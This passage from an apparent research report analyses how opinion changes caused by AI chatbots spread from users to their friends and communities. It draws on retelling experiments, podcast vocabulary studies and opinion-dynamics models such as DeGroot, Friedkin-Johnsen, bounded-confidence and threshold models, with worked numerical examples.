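When people do talk about what they have read, they leave things out. Carlson (2019), in *Through the Grapevine*, measured this with a version of the telephone game, in which players whisper a message from one person to the next. Participants read a Reuters article, based on a government report, about the US economy in the first quarter of 2017, and wrote a message telling someone else about it.

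The news article shared far more of its wording with the government report than the participants' messages did. The messages were much shorter and less precise than the article, and they reflected their writers' politics. Donald Trump had become president that quarter, and Republicans described the economy more positively than Democrats did, although everyone had read the same text.

In a second experiment, with a nationally representative sample, Carlson randomly assigned people to read either the article or one of these messages. People who read the article generally did better on a quiz about its contents. But people learned just as many facts from a message if it came from someone who belonged to their party and knew more about politics than they did.

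The loss was even larger for opinions. In *Learning about politics from others gives you less information* (2019), a short account of the research, Carlson reports that people who read the article came to think the economy was doing worse, while people who read a message retelling it did not, on average, change their view.

This looks very different from the television experiment, where people who heard about the news second-hand could change their opinions more than those who watched it. Carlson's participants read a few sentences from a stranger, whereas Druckman and colleagues' participants talked face to face and could ask questions or feel pressure to agree. Carlson's messages also leaned in both directions, so a cheerful Republican summary and a gloomy Democratic one could each have swayed its readers without changing the average. Carlson notes that the study covered a single, not very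 exciting topic and did not reproduce conversations between people who know each other.

Longer chains change the message further. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier had 105 volunteers in 15 groups pass on news about the risks of an antibacterial agent, as described in *Social networks may be exaggerating risk of news events* (2015). The message became shorter as more people passed it on, and the volunteers' own biases distorted it. Melumad, Meyer and Kim found that news stories lost facts and became more opinionated and more negative as people retold them one after another, according to *Playing the Broken Phone Game*, a summary by the American Marketing Association.

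A retold argument is probably less persuasive because it leaves out facts. In the first large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If a chatbot gives Maria twelve such claims and she remembers three, her friends miss nine, which corresponds to about 2.7 points less persuasion. This estimate is rough because the 0.3-point figure is an association found in conversations with a chatbot, and friends may trust Maria more than they would trust an AI.

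Retelling can also change the direction of an effect. If a chatbot gives a supporter and an opponent of a tram line the same balanced answer about its cost, the supporter may tell friends that the line is affordable, and the opponent may tell other friends that it is expensive. This can happen even if neither user's opinion has moved much. An analyst who looked only at the chatbot's answer, or only at the users' average opinion, would miss the effects on both groups of friends.

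Most of the detail in a long article or chat probably disappears in the first retelling, when someone reduces it to a few sentences. The next person starts from a message that is already short and has less to cut, so researchers should not assume that every later retelling loses as much as the one they measured.

Users can avoid this loss by copying and pasting a chatbot's full answer, which gives the recipient every claim in it, true or false. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiments left more than three quarters of AI paragraphs unedited, so written text may pass on much more of a chatbot's influence than conversation does.

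Carlson (2024) estimates in *Through the Grapevine* that about one third of Americans learn about politics mainly secondhand, from their peers in conversation or on social media.

### Why a strategy can survive many retellings

Some things survive being passed on several times. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, followed a machine's discovery through a series of human learners. Their 1,155 participants earned points by making ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and 400 points each. Most people avoided losses and took the best link available at each move, which earns at most 2,000 points. A better strategy is to accept three losses of 50 points early on, because this opens up the links worth 400. The maximum is then

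$$3 \times (-50) + 7 \times 400 = 2{,}650.$$

Only one of the 600 participants in 15 human-only populations discovered this strategy. A small machine-learning program found it within five minutes of training on 1,000 networks.

The researchers set up 15 more populations, each with three of these programs and five people in the first generation, followed by four generations of eight people. Each new participant chose a player from the previous generation, watched and copied that player's recorded moves, practised alone, and then recorded moves for the next generation. Only the second generation could copy a machine, so later participants were in the position of non-users several steps away from the system.

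In 9 of the 15 populations, the strategy survived through the last human generation. In the other 6, people picked it up from the machines but later generations lost it. In each generation, about 30% to 50% of participants wrote that they were accepting losses deliberately, which shows that many understood what they had learned.

Populations that began with machines outscored all-human populations, but their lead shrank from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to about 229 points three generations later. If the same share was lost each generation, about 83% of the lead survived each time, since 0.83³ is roughly 229/405. Both estimates of the lead have wide margins of error, so the true rate could be quite different.

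An opinion may not survive being passed on as well as the game strategy did, because it has no score attached. Participants saw the average scores of five possible teachers before choosing one, and 86.7% chose the highest scorer. In the first generation of learners, 90% chose a machine, although nobody told them which players were machines. Participants also played the game themselves after watching, so they could notice if they had copied the strategy badly. Part of their pay depended on how well their own learners did, which gave them a reason to demonstrate the strategy clearly.

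Maria's friends have none of this help. They cannot look up whose opinion of the tram bond has earned the most points, so they will probably listen to whoever they like or trust. If Maria misremembers the cost of the line, nothing in the conversation corrects her. Brinkmann and colleagues also ran computer simulations with noisier payoffs or with learners who were less sensitive to differences in performance. Under those conditions, the better strategy did not spread or last.

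Opinions have the advantage of being easy to state. In pilot experiments, strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves were too hard for people to learn and pass on. "Vote yes on the tram" can pass through any number of people unchanged, even if the reasons for it are lost after the first person. But people can repeat a slogan correctly without believing it.

Some AI influence lies between these cases. In Guingrich and colleagues' example, a study group adopts an AI's way of explaining a theory, and the members can see each other's grades. If the method seems to lead to good grades, it might spread more like a winning strategy than like an opinion about trams.

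### ChatGPT's vocabulary in podcasts

People can also pick up AI habits that bring no obvious benefit. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for words characteristic of ChatGPT in everyday speech. The 2026 version covers 824,634 podcast episodes, which the researchers selected for unscripted conversation so that speakers would not be reading out AI-written text.

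A synthetic control estimates how often people would have used a word like "delve" without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had followed a similar course before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than this estimate. The share was 32% higher than estimated in education podcasts and 31% higher in business podcasts, but only 9% higher in a general sample and slightly lower in sports podcasts.

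The paper also includes an experiment with 496 people, which tests whether users pick up a chatbot's words. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

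The podcasts do not show whether these habits reach non-users, because Yakura and colleagues have no data on which speakers used ChatGPT. A host who says "delve" may have picked it up from the chatbot, from a colleague's AI-written email or from another podcast. The researchers interpret the increases outside science and technology as a sign that the words were spreading to the wider public. But the same pattern would appear if business and sports podcasters used ChatGPT themselves, but less than science podcasters did. In the paper's simulation, a word favoured by a well-connected source spreads to people who have no contact with that source, which shows only that such spread is possible.

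The increase in "delve" did not last. By the final six months of the data, which end in April 2026, its use had fallen 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. Newer models use the word less, and by then many people had learned to recognize it as a sign of AI writing and may have started to avoid it. Other words common in AI writing, such as "showcase" and "meticulous", remained more common than before.

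If people did avoid the word because of its source, they may also give less weight to a friend's argument, or even resist it, when they recognize it as a chatbot's. Spillover would then depend on whether users say where they got their ideas. None of the studies of retelling varied this.

### Users' friends and families

None of these experiments randomly gave some people a chatbot and then measured the opinions of their friends or families. Such a trial would test the whole path from chatbot to user to non-user. It should be feasible, because political scientists have already measured how encouraging one person to vote affects that person's household and Facebook friends.

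A vaccine trial by Hou and colleagues (2025), which Costello and colleagues cite, has part of this design. It gave parents a chatbot intended to raise HPV vaccination among their daughters. A daughter who never uses the chatbot can still be vaccinated because her parent used it. However, the parent may have made that decision alone, so a higher vaccination rate would not show that the daughters' opinions had changed.

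*Field Experiments of Social Influence and Contagion with AI-Assisted Bots* (Oda, Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which human accounts and clearly labelled bots leave comments on Reddit, give symbolic awards on Wikipedia or donate to school projects on DonorsChoose. The researchers track both the recipients and people who only observe. The conference abstract gives no results. Observers who see a bot's comment also read the AI's words directly, so even a large effect would not show how much a human user passes on.

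Without a trial of users' friends, an analyst has to borrow a figure from other settings. Suppose Maria moved 20 points. If her friends responded like the readers of Carlson's messages, they would not move on average. If they moved half as far as she did, like the non-watchers in mixed-party groups, each would move 10 points. If they moved twice as far, like the non-watchers in same-party groups, each would move 40 points, although some of that movement might have happened over dinner even if Maria had not used a chatbot.

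## Predicting spread when people average their friends' opinions

Until researchers run a trial on users' friends, analysts have to use a model to estimate how far AI-induced opinion change spreads through a whole town. The simplest models assume that people move towards the average of the opinions they hear. An analyst can do this calculation by hand for four people or by computer for 80,000.

### The DeGroot model

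The statistician Morris DeGroot described the best-known version in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). Time passes in rounds. In each round, every person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions from the round before:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion after $t$ rounds, and the influence weight $W_{ij}$ is how much person $j$'s opinion counts when person $i$ updates theirs. Each person's weights add up to 1, and people can give some weight to their own current opinion.

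Suppose Maria and her three friends all start at 40, and a chatbot moves Maria to 60. In each round, each of the four adopts the average opinion of the other three. After one round, Maria is at 40 and each friend is at (60 + 40 + 40) / 3 = 46.7. After two rounds, Maria is at 46.7 and her friends are at 44.4. The swings get smaller and everyone settles at 45, so the chatbot's 20-point push on Maria becomes a 5-point shift for each of the four.

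Golub (2026) explains in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* that opinions always reach a consensus like this under two conditions. Everyone must be able to influence everyone else, directly or through other people, and influence must not travel in a fixed cycle. If Maria listened only to her friends and they listened only to her, the opinions 60 and 40 would swap every round forever. This would stop if each person also gave a little weight to their own current opinion.

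The consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions, $\sum_i c_i x_i(0)$. The shares $c_i$ add up to 1 and satisfy

$$c_i = \sum_j c_j W_{ji}.$$

A person's share therefore depends on how much other people listen to them and on how large those people's own shares are. Golub points out that a single listener can make someone influential if that listener is influential too.

In this model, users and non-users all end up with the same opinion in the long run. Three quarters of the total effect in Maria's group is on people who never used the chatbot.

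### A source that never changes its view

Maria's friends can partly reverse her change of opinion about the tram bond, but they cannot change the chatbot's answer, which stays roughly the same until the developer updates it. In the DeGroot model, such a source gives all its weight to its own opinion.

*Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) cites Berger's result that opinions reach a consensus if and only if, after some number of rounds, at least one participant's starting opinion has some weight in everyone's current opinion. A chatbot with a fixed view meets this condition if it can influence every person, directly or through others. Because the chatbot never changes its view, the only possible consensus is that view.

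Suppose all four friends start at 40 and the chatbot stays at 80. In every round, Maria gives the chatbot 10% of her weight and divides the rest equally among her friends, who listen equally to her and to each other. The group's average takes about 27 rounds to reach 60, and eventually all four reach 80, although only Maria used the chatbot.

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Maximising the Influence of Temporary Participants in Opinion Formation*, worked out what happens if the source, such as an advertiser, takes part in only $k$ rounds. If people reach a consensus among themselves before each contact, the source closes this fraction of the gap between their opinion and its own:

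$$1 - (1 - cw)^k.$$

Here $w$ is the weight the audience gives the source, and $c$ is the audience's combined share in the consensus. For Maria's group, $c$ is 1/4 and $w$ is 0.1, so ten contacts would close 22% of the gap, or about 9 of the 40 points. The size of the audience matters only through $c$, so reaching a few influential people can have the same effect as reaching many people with little influence.

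The model's prediction that one unchanging source would win over a whole town is hard to believe. Local newspapers can keep the same editorial line for decades without persuading all their readers and their readers' friends. The prediction follows from the model's assumption that people have no lasting attachment to the opinions they started with.

### Adding stubbornness

Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, added such an attachment:

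$$x_i(t+1) = s_i\,x_i(0) + (1-s_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

The stubbornness $s_i$ is the weight a person keeps on their starting opinion when they average in the opinions of others. If $s_i = 0$ for everyone, this is the DeGroot model, and a person with $s_i = 1$ never changes their opinion. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes the starting opinion as innate, private and fixed, while the opinion a person expresses changes from round to round.

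Stubbornness greatly reduces the influence of an unchanging source. If all four friends have a stubbornness of 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the chatbot at 80 moves Maria from 40 to only 42.3 and her friends to 40.6. The average rise is about 1 point instead of 40.

Tsirtsis and colleagues use this model in their work on AI-edited posts and cite studies that tested it on human groups, including book clubs and the negotiations over the 2015 Paris climate agreement. The studies all predate ChatGPT, so they support the averaging rule for how people influence each other but do not show how much weight people give to a chatbot.

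To find the final effect of a one-off push, collect the stubbornness values in a diagonal matrix $S$ and let $I$ be the identity matrix. When opinions have stopped changing, they satisfy

$$x^* = S\,x(0) + (I-S)W x^*.$$

Now add a push $p_i$ to each user's starting opinion, with $p_i = 0$ for non-users. Subtracting the equation without the push from the equation with it leaves an equation for the final shift $\Delta$:

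$$\Delta = S p + (I-S)W\Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \left[I-(I-S)W\right]^{-1} S p.$$

Because the starting opinions cancel out, an analyst needs only the pushes, the stubbornness values and the influence weights to predict the shift.

The inverse matrix is shorthand for a sum over longer and longer chains of conversation. With $C = (I-S)W$,

$$\Delta = Sp + CSp + C^2Sp + \dots$$

The first term is the part of the push that users keep, the second is what their listeners take from them, and the third is what those people's listeners take in turn. If everyone has a stubbornness of 0.5, people at each further step pass on half of what they hear.

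The calculation assumes that the chatbot permanently changed Maria's starting opinion. If it changed only what she said that week, and her starting opinion remained 40, nobody's final opinion would shift. Much of a chatbot's effect fades within a month, so an analyst who measured a push of 20 points right after a chat might enter about 8 points in the calculation.

### One user and three friends

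Suppose Maria is the only user, the lasting push on her is 12 points, and everyone has a stubbornness of 0.5. Let $u$ be Maria's final shift and $f$ each friend's. If all four listen equally to the other three, then

$$u = 0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 f, \qquad f = 0.5\left(\tfrac{1}{3}u + \tfrac{2}{3}f\right).$$

The second equation gives $f = u/4$. Putting this into the first gives $u = 6 + u/8$, so Maria ends 6.86 points higher and each friend 1.71 points higher. The changes add up to 12 points, the same as the push, and 43% of the total occurs among non-users.

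Now suppose the friends listen only to Maria, and she still listens equally to them. The equations become

$$u = 6 + 0.5 f, \qquad f = 0.5 u.$$

Maria ends 8 points higher and each friend 4 points higher. The total shift is 20 points, 60% of it among non-users. Maria also keeps more of her own shift than before, because the friends she listens to have moved further towards her.

If the chatbot had persuaded one of the friends instead, say Ben, much less would have spread. Ben's shift is $b = 6 + 0.5u$, each of the other two friends moves by $f = 0.5u$, and Maria moves by half the average of the three:

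$$u = 0.5 \times \frac{b + 2f}{3}.$$

Solving these gives 6.67 points for Ben, 1.33 for Maria and 0.67 for each of the other two, or 9.33 in total.

| Who listens to whom | Person pushed by 12 points | That person's final shift | Everyone else's combined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone listens equally to the other three | Maria | 6.86 | 5.14 | 12 |
| Friends listen only to Maria | Maria | 8 | 12 | 20 |
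| Friends listen only to Maria | Ben | 6.67 | 2.67 | 9.33 |

### Downstream weight

The downstream weight of a person is the total change in everyone's final opinion caused by a push of one unit on that person. When her friends listen only to her, Maria's is 20 / 12 = 1.67, and each friend's is 9.33 / 12 = 0.78. When everyone listens equally, all four have a downstream weight of 1. In general, person $i$'s downstream weight is the sum of a column of the matrix in the formula for $\Delta$:

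$$d_i = \sum_k \left(\left[I-(I-S)W\right]^{-1}S\right)_{ki}.$$

The average of Maria's and her friends' weights is (1.67 + 3 × 0.78) / 4 = 1. The weights average 1 in every network in the model. If a push raised everyone's starting opinion by one point, every opinion that people hear would also rise by one point, and everyone would end one point higher. With $N$ people, the total rise would be $N$ points. Because the effects of separate pushes add up, the $N$ downstream weights must also sum to $N$, so if some people have weights above 1, others must have weights below 1.

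Downstream weight can differ greatly from person to person. If nobody listens to Maria, hers equals her stubbornness, 0.5, because her friends pull her halfway back and she passes nothing on. A teacher whose thirty pupils listen only to her, and who gives equal weight to each of them, has a downstream weight of 10.67, while each pupil's is 0.68. In the tram example that opened the report, a push of 20 points changed the four opinions by 28 points in total, a downstream weight of 1.4.

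Economists use a similar measure, which Golub describes as a person's "keyness": the effect of a small change in their circumstances on the total activity of a network. Researchers have used it to identify criminals whose presence leads others to commit a lot of crime. In the opinion model, downstream weight is keyness multiplied by stubbornness, because a person keeps only that fraction of a push before passing any of it on.

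The average shift across the population is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i\,p_i.$$

If the users' downstream weights are typical, the average shift in opinion equals the average push. Conversation then moves some of the effect from users to non-users without increasing the total. The rough ceiling for chatbot use before the US midterms was an average push of about 0.75 points. Spillover would raise the average shift above this figure only if people listen to these users more than to others. If the users' downstream weights averaged 1.3, the average shift would be about 0.98 points.

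The averaging rule conflicts with some of the evidence on discussion. Under the rule, a one-off push can never move a listener further than it moved the person who received the largest push, so averaging alone cannot explain why non-viewers in the same-party discussion groups of Druckman and colleagues' television experiment moved further than people who had only watched. The rule also gives a friend's opinion the same weight however far it is from the listener's own, unlike models with cut-offs, in which people ignore opinions too distant from theirs.

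### When AI edits every post

A chatbot that persuades Maria once gives her one push. A writing assistant that edits all her posts changes what her friends hear in every round. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by adding the AI's edits to the Friedkin–Johnsen update. If person $j$ holds opinion $x_j(t)$, their readers see an edited version $y_j(t)$ and average that instead:

$$x_i(t+1) = s_i\,x_i(0) + (1-s_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,y_j(t).$$

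A simple calculation shows why a repeated push can grow when a one-off push does not. Suppose everyone has the same stubbornness $s$ and receives as much influence weight from others as they give. After a one-off push of $p$ points, the total final shift $T$ satisfies

$$T = s\,p + (1-s)\,T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = p.$$

If an assistant instead adds $b$ points to everything one person posts, the addition arrives again in every round, on top of the shift from earlier rounds:

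$$T = (1-s)(T+b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{1-s}{s}\,b.$$

With a stubbornness of 0.5, a repeated edit that adds 12 points each time shifts opinion by 12 points in total, the same as a one-off push of that size. With a stubbornness of 0.25, the repeated edit shifts opinion by 36 points, while the one-off push still shifts it by 12. Repetition therefore amplifies a bias only when people are not too stubborn.

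Editing also shifts more of the effect onto non-users. If everyone in Maria's group listens equally and has a stubbornness of 0.5, the assistant's 12 points raise each friend's opinion by 3.43 and Maria's by 1.71. About 86% of the total change occurs in non-users, compared with 43% when the chatbot persuades Maria directly. Maria's own opinion changes only because her friends repeat the view the assistant added back to her.

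In the formula that Tsirtsis and colleagues derive, edits become weaker as opinions approach a point that the AI treats as neutral, $\nu$. An opinion $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes

$$y = m x + (1-m)\nu,$$

where $m$ is the share of the original opinion that survives the edit. If the AI edits everyone's starting opinion once, the average changes by

$$B = (1-m)\left(\nu - \bar{x}(0)\right),$$

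where $\bar{x}(0)$ is the average starting opinion. If it edits everyone's posts in every round, the average opinion eventually shifts by

$$\frac{1-s}{s+(1-s)(1-m)} \times B.$$

This holds when everyone is equally stubborn and receives as much influence weight as they give. The shift is larger than $B$ whenever $m(1-s) > s$.

For a numerical case, let the average starting opinion be 0.4, the neutral point 0.9, and the share that survives 90%. A single edit then moves the average by 0.05, or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The long-run shift depends on stubbornness:

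| Stubbornness | Amplification | Long-run shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 23.7 |

As stubbornness approaches zero, the shift approaches 50 points, which takes everyone to the AI's neutral point. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes. Without stubbornness, everyone ends up with that opinion, as they do with the unchanging source in the DeGroot model. The amplification takes few rounds. With a stubbornness of 0.3, at most a tenth of the distance to the final opinions remains after five rounds, although the length of a round is not defined in the model and could be a day or a month.

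### Simulations on real networks

The formula assumes that everyone uses the AI. To relax this assumption, Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations on a Twitter network of about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. At the start of each run, they randomly picked a fraction of users as adopters, whose posts always went through the AI, while everyone else posted unedited. They estimated the edits from the measured bias of Gemma 3 12B on each topic. They repeated each 100-round simulation 20 times with different random draws.

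In the main simulation of opinions on abortion, 40% of users started out leaning in favour, and the average stubbornness was 0.3. Without AI, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side. Gemma's edits favour abortion, and the average opinion moved further towards "in favour" as the share of adopters rose. Across topics, more biased edits went with a larger shift in the long-run average. The Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

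Tsirtsis and colleagues then varied the users' stubbornness and the share who started in favour, with 60% of users as adopters. The shift was largest when people were not very stubborn, the two sides were almost equal in size, and the AI favoured the smaller one. Across many combinations of settings, the long-run shift was at most 8.9 times as large as the average bias from editing everyone's starting opinion once. This maximum is not typical, and a high ratio can still mean a modest shift. For example, 8.9 times a bias of half a point is about 4.5 points.

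The paper reports only averages for the whole population, but the update rule gives a rough idea of how much non-adopters would shift. An adopter's own opinion changes only through what other people post. Since the adopters are a random sample, they see about the same share of edited posts as non-adopters, so the two groups should shift by similar amounts. In a network with 60% adopters, roughly 40% of the total shift would therefore occur among people who never used the AI. Researchers who surveyed both groups might find almost no difference between them and wrongly conclude that the AI had no effect.

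The simulations rely on some strong assumptions. They assume that readers perceive the same opinion in a text that classifiers do, that readers give an edited post the same weight as one the person wrote alone, and that adopters accept every edit. The follower links are real, but following an account is weak evidence of how much a user listens to it.

The simple formula predicts that less stubborn people move further towards the AI's side, but this may not hold when stubbornness changes during a run. In one variant, people became less stubborn when the posts they saw differed from their starting opinions. The stronger this effect was, the less far the average opinion ended up towards the AI's side. The formula is therefore safest for comparing populations whose stubbornness stays fixed.

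### An AI that learns from the opinions it shapes

So far, the AI's own view has stayed the same. But developers train new models partly on what people write, and some of that writing reflects what people learned from earlier models. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add this feedback to the DeGroot model. The AI's output $a(t)$ is a mixture of its previous output and the population's current opinions:

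$$a(t+1) = \rho\,a(t) + (1-\rho)\sum_i \alpha_i\,x_i(t).$$

The training weights $\alpha_i$ determine how much each person's opinion counts in the AI's training data, and a lower $\rho$ means faster updating. People then average the AI's output with what they hear from others:

$$x_i(t+1) = (1-r_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t) + r_i\,a(t),$$

where $r_i$ is how much person $i$ relies on the AI.

Everyone still reaches a consensus, even if only one person uses the AI, so non-users end up with the same opinion as users. The consensus is still a weighted average of people's initial opinions because this AI, unlike a chatbot with a fixed view, adds no opinion of its own. It changes only how much weight each person's initial opinion gets.

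Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority group, and people are four times as likely to have a link to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The majority starts at 60 and the minority at 30, so the population average is 50. Without AI, the consensus is 52.5, because members of the majority receive more than their share of attention. Now let everyone give the AI 10% of their weight, and let it keep half of its previous output in each round. The result depends on the training data:

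| Majority's share of the training data | Consensus |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53.7 |
| 67% (its share of the population) | 51.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 |

The AI brings the consensus closer to the population average when its data represent the groups in proportion to their size, and pushes it further away when the majority dominates the data. With these group sizes, Acemoglu and colleagues' results imply that the consensus always becomes less representative when more than 80% of the data come from the majority, and that the distortion grows as the groups become more segregated. Giving the minority more weight can correct the imbalance or overcorrect it.

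Their main result concerns a developer who does not know exactly how segregated people are or how much each group relies on the AI. If the AI updates slowly enough, some range of training weights improves the consensus in all the situations they consider. If it updates too quickly, no such range exists, because the AI keeps learning from opinions it has just influenced. This requirement is very strict, since the same weights have to help whether a group relies on the AI hardly at all or almost completely, and even when segregation is very high. A fast-updating AI could therefore still improve the consensus in a particular town.

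Acemoglu and colleagues compare the consensus with the average of people's starting estimates because, in their model, those estimates are independent and equally accurate guesses at a fact. On a question such as whether to build a tram line, the average is not a correct answer, so a consensus that differs from it shows only that some people's views have gained more influence than others'. On factual topics, they find that separate AI systems, each trained on the group that knows most about a topic, always give better results than having no AI, and that replacing them with a single system makes the result worse for at least one topic.

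An assistant can also learn from just one person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models personal assistants that each form a picture of their user's values and pull the user back towards it. The paper compares this pull to stubbornness, except that the assistant's picture slowly changes as the user does. Everyone in the model has an assistant, but the comparison suggests what might happen in a town where only some people do. If an assistant learned Maria's new opinion of the tram and raised her stubbornness from 0.5 to 0.8, and everyone in her group listened equally to the other three, her downstream weight would rise from 1 to 1.47. Her friends would be less able to talk her out of what the chatbot told her, and she would have more time to persuade them.

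## Predicting spread when people ignore distant views or wait for several sources

People may not always average a friend's opinion into their own. If a chatbot persuades someone of a view her friends find absurd, they may stop listening to her, and many people will not put a campaign sign in their window until several neighbours have. Models that include these behaviours can predict very different amounts of spillover from the same initial change in users' opinions.

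### Bounded confidence

In a bounded-confidence model, people average only the opinions that lie within a set distance of their own. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, write the rule as

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|I_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in I_i(t)} x_j(t), \qquad I_i(t) = \{\,j : |x_i(t)-x_j(t)| \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the cut-off, and $I_i(t)$ is the set of people, including person $i$, whose opinions are within that distance of person $i$'s. Person $i$ gives equal weight to everyone in the set and none to anyone else.

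Suppose Maria and her three friends all start at 50, the cut-off is 10, and a chatbot pushes Maria to 59. All four are still within range of each other, so each adopts the average, (59 + 50 + 50 + 50) / 4 = 52.25. If the chatbot pushes her to 62 instead, she is out of range, so she stays at 62 and her friends stay at 50. Plain averaging with equal weights would have taken all four to 53.

A larger change in the user can therefore mean less spillover. When the push grows from 9 to 12 points, the friends' combined shift falls from 6.75 points to zero, while Maria's final shift rises from 2.25 to 12. A developer who surveyed only users would see the larger effect in the case where non-users are unaffected.

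The spread also depends on timing and on each person's cut-off. If the chatbot moves Maria in two steps of 6 points and she talks to her friends in between, she never leaves their range. If Maria will listen to people up to 15 points away but her friends still stop at 10, they pull her back to 53 in the first round and only then start listening to her.

| What happens to Maria | Her final shift | Each friend's final shift |
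|---|---|---|
| One push of 9 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| One push of 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Two pushes of 6, with a conversation after each | 3 | 3 |
| One push of 12, but Maria's own cut-off is 15 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Spillover can even go in the opposite direction to the push. Suppose Maria is at 50 and her friends are at 61, just too far away for them to discuss the tram. An upward push of 1 point brings her within range, and all four settle at 58.5. Maria has moved up 8.5 points, but each friend has moved down 2.5 points because they now listen to someone less enthusiastic. This happens because the push changes who talks to whom, and it cannot happen under plain averaging.

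Deffuant, Neau and colleagues developed a similar model in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (2000), in which people meet in random pairs. If their opinions differ by less than the cut-off, each moves part of the way towards the other. Otherwise, neither opinion changes. The researchers explain the cut-off by suggesting that people with very different views may not bother to talk, perhaps because of misunderstanding, conflicts of interest or social pressure.

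In the simulations, opinions started out spread evenly over the scale and gathered into separate clusters, whose members agreed with each other and no longer influenced anyone else. The maximum number of large clusters was roughly the length of the scale divided by twice the cut-off. On a scale from 0 to 100, a cut-off of 10 gives about five clusters, and a cut-off of 50 gives one. Some people who started about halfway between two clusters could end up in either, depending on whom they happened to meet. A small push could decide which cluster such a person joins and, with a cut-off of 10, change their final opinion by about 20 points.

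In the averaging models, each person has a fixed downstream weight. No such weight exists when people ignore distant views or wait for several sources. An analyst instead has to simulate the effect of a specific push on a specific group of people, and needs to know everyone's opinions beforehand.

### When each contact is a chance to convert someone

Some changes are closer to yes or no than to a number on a scale, such as whether a person signs a petition or repeats a claim. Contagion models describe how such changes spread. In these models, "adoption" means switching to yes.

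In an independent cascade, each new adopter gets one chance to convert each contact, with probability $q$. If $k$ of a person's contacts have adopted, the probability that at least one has succeeded is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

With $q$ at 0.2, a person has a 20% chance of adopting if one friend has adopted, 36% if two have and 49% if three have. Each extra friend adds less than the one before.

The expected size of a cascade depends on how many people each adopter converts. If each adopter talks to $m$ people who have not heard the claim, they convert $R = mq$ of them on average. If $R$ is below 1, one user leads to an average of $1/(1-R)$ adopters, counting the user. With four listeners each and $q = 0.2$, $R$ is 0.8 and the total is 5, so one user leads to four converted non-users on average. If $q$ falls to 0.15, that number drops to 1.5. If $R$ is above 1, the claim can keep spreading until everyone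 has heard it.

The calculation assumes that people's listeners do not overlap and that an argument stays equally convincing each time it is retold. The second assumption is doubtful because retelling usually strips out facts. If users convince 20% of their listeners but the non-users who pass the argument on convince only 10% of theirs, the expected number of converted non-users falls from 4 to about 1.3.

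To calculate the average shift in opinion from the number of conversions, an analyst needs to know how far a conversion moves someone on the scale. If a conversion moves a person from 40 to 60, four converted non-users add up to 80 points of spillover.

### Waiting for several people

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, considered decisions that become easier once others have made them, such as joining a strike or a riot. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. If $F(r)$ is the share of people whose threshold is at most $r$, and $r(t)$ is the share who have acted by round $t$, then

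$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)].$$

Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 instead has a threshold of 2, the riot stops after one person. The two crowds are almost identical, so the size of a riot is weak evidence about what the people in it wanted.

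This sensitivity also appears when thresholds are less neatly arranged. If they follow a bell curve with an average of 25 people and a standard deviation of 12.2, the equation predicts that about 6 people in 100 will riot. If the standard deviation is 12.3, a difference too small for any survey to measure, it predicts that nearly all of them will.

One more chatbot user can tip a group in the same way. Suppose ten neighbours are deciding whether to put up a sign supporting the tram. A chatbot convinces Maria, who puts one up. Of the other nine, Ben and one other neighbour have a threshold of two signs, and the remaining seven have thresholds of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. One sign is not enough for any of them, so nobody else puts one up. Now suppose the chatbot also convinces Ben. Two signs are enough for the other neighbour with a threshold of two, whose sign is the third. That is enough for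 the neighbour with a threshold of three, and so on until all ten have signs.

With one user, no non-user puts up a sign, but with two users, eight do. A third user would add nothing. The two users convert an average of four non-users each, although either user alone would have converted none. If the other neighbour had needed to see three signs, the group would have stopped at two signs.

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguish simple contagion, in which one contact is enough, from complex contagion, in which people need confirmation from several. Long ties, which connect distant parts of a network, help simple contagion spread. If Maria has a cousin across town, a rumour can spread there through the cousin alone. But if people there need to hear from two supporters, one cousin will not convince them. Centola and Macy found that as the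 number of contacts people need rises, long ties can slow the spread, and the width of the bridges between groups, meaning the number of ties that run side by side, matters most.

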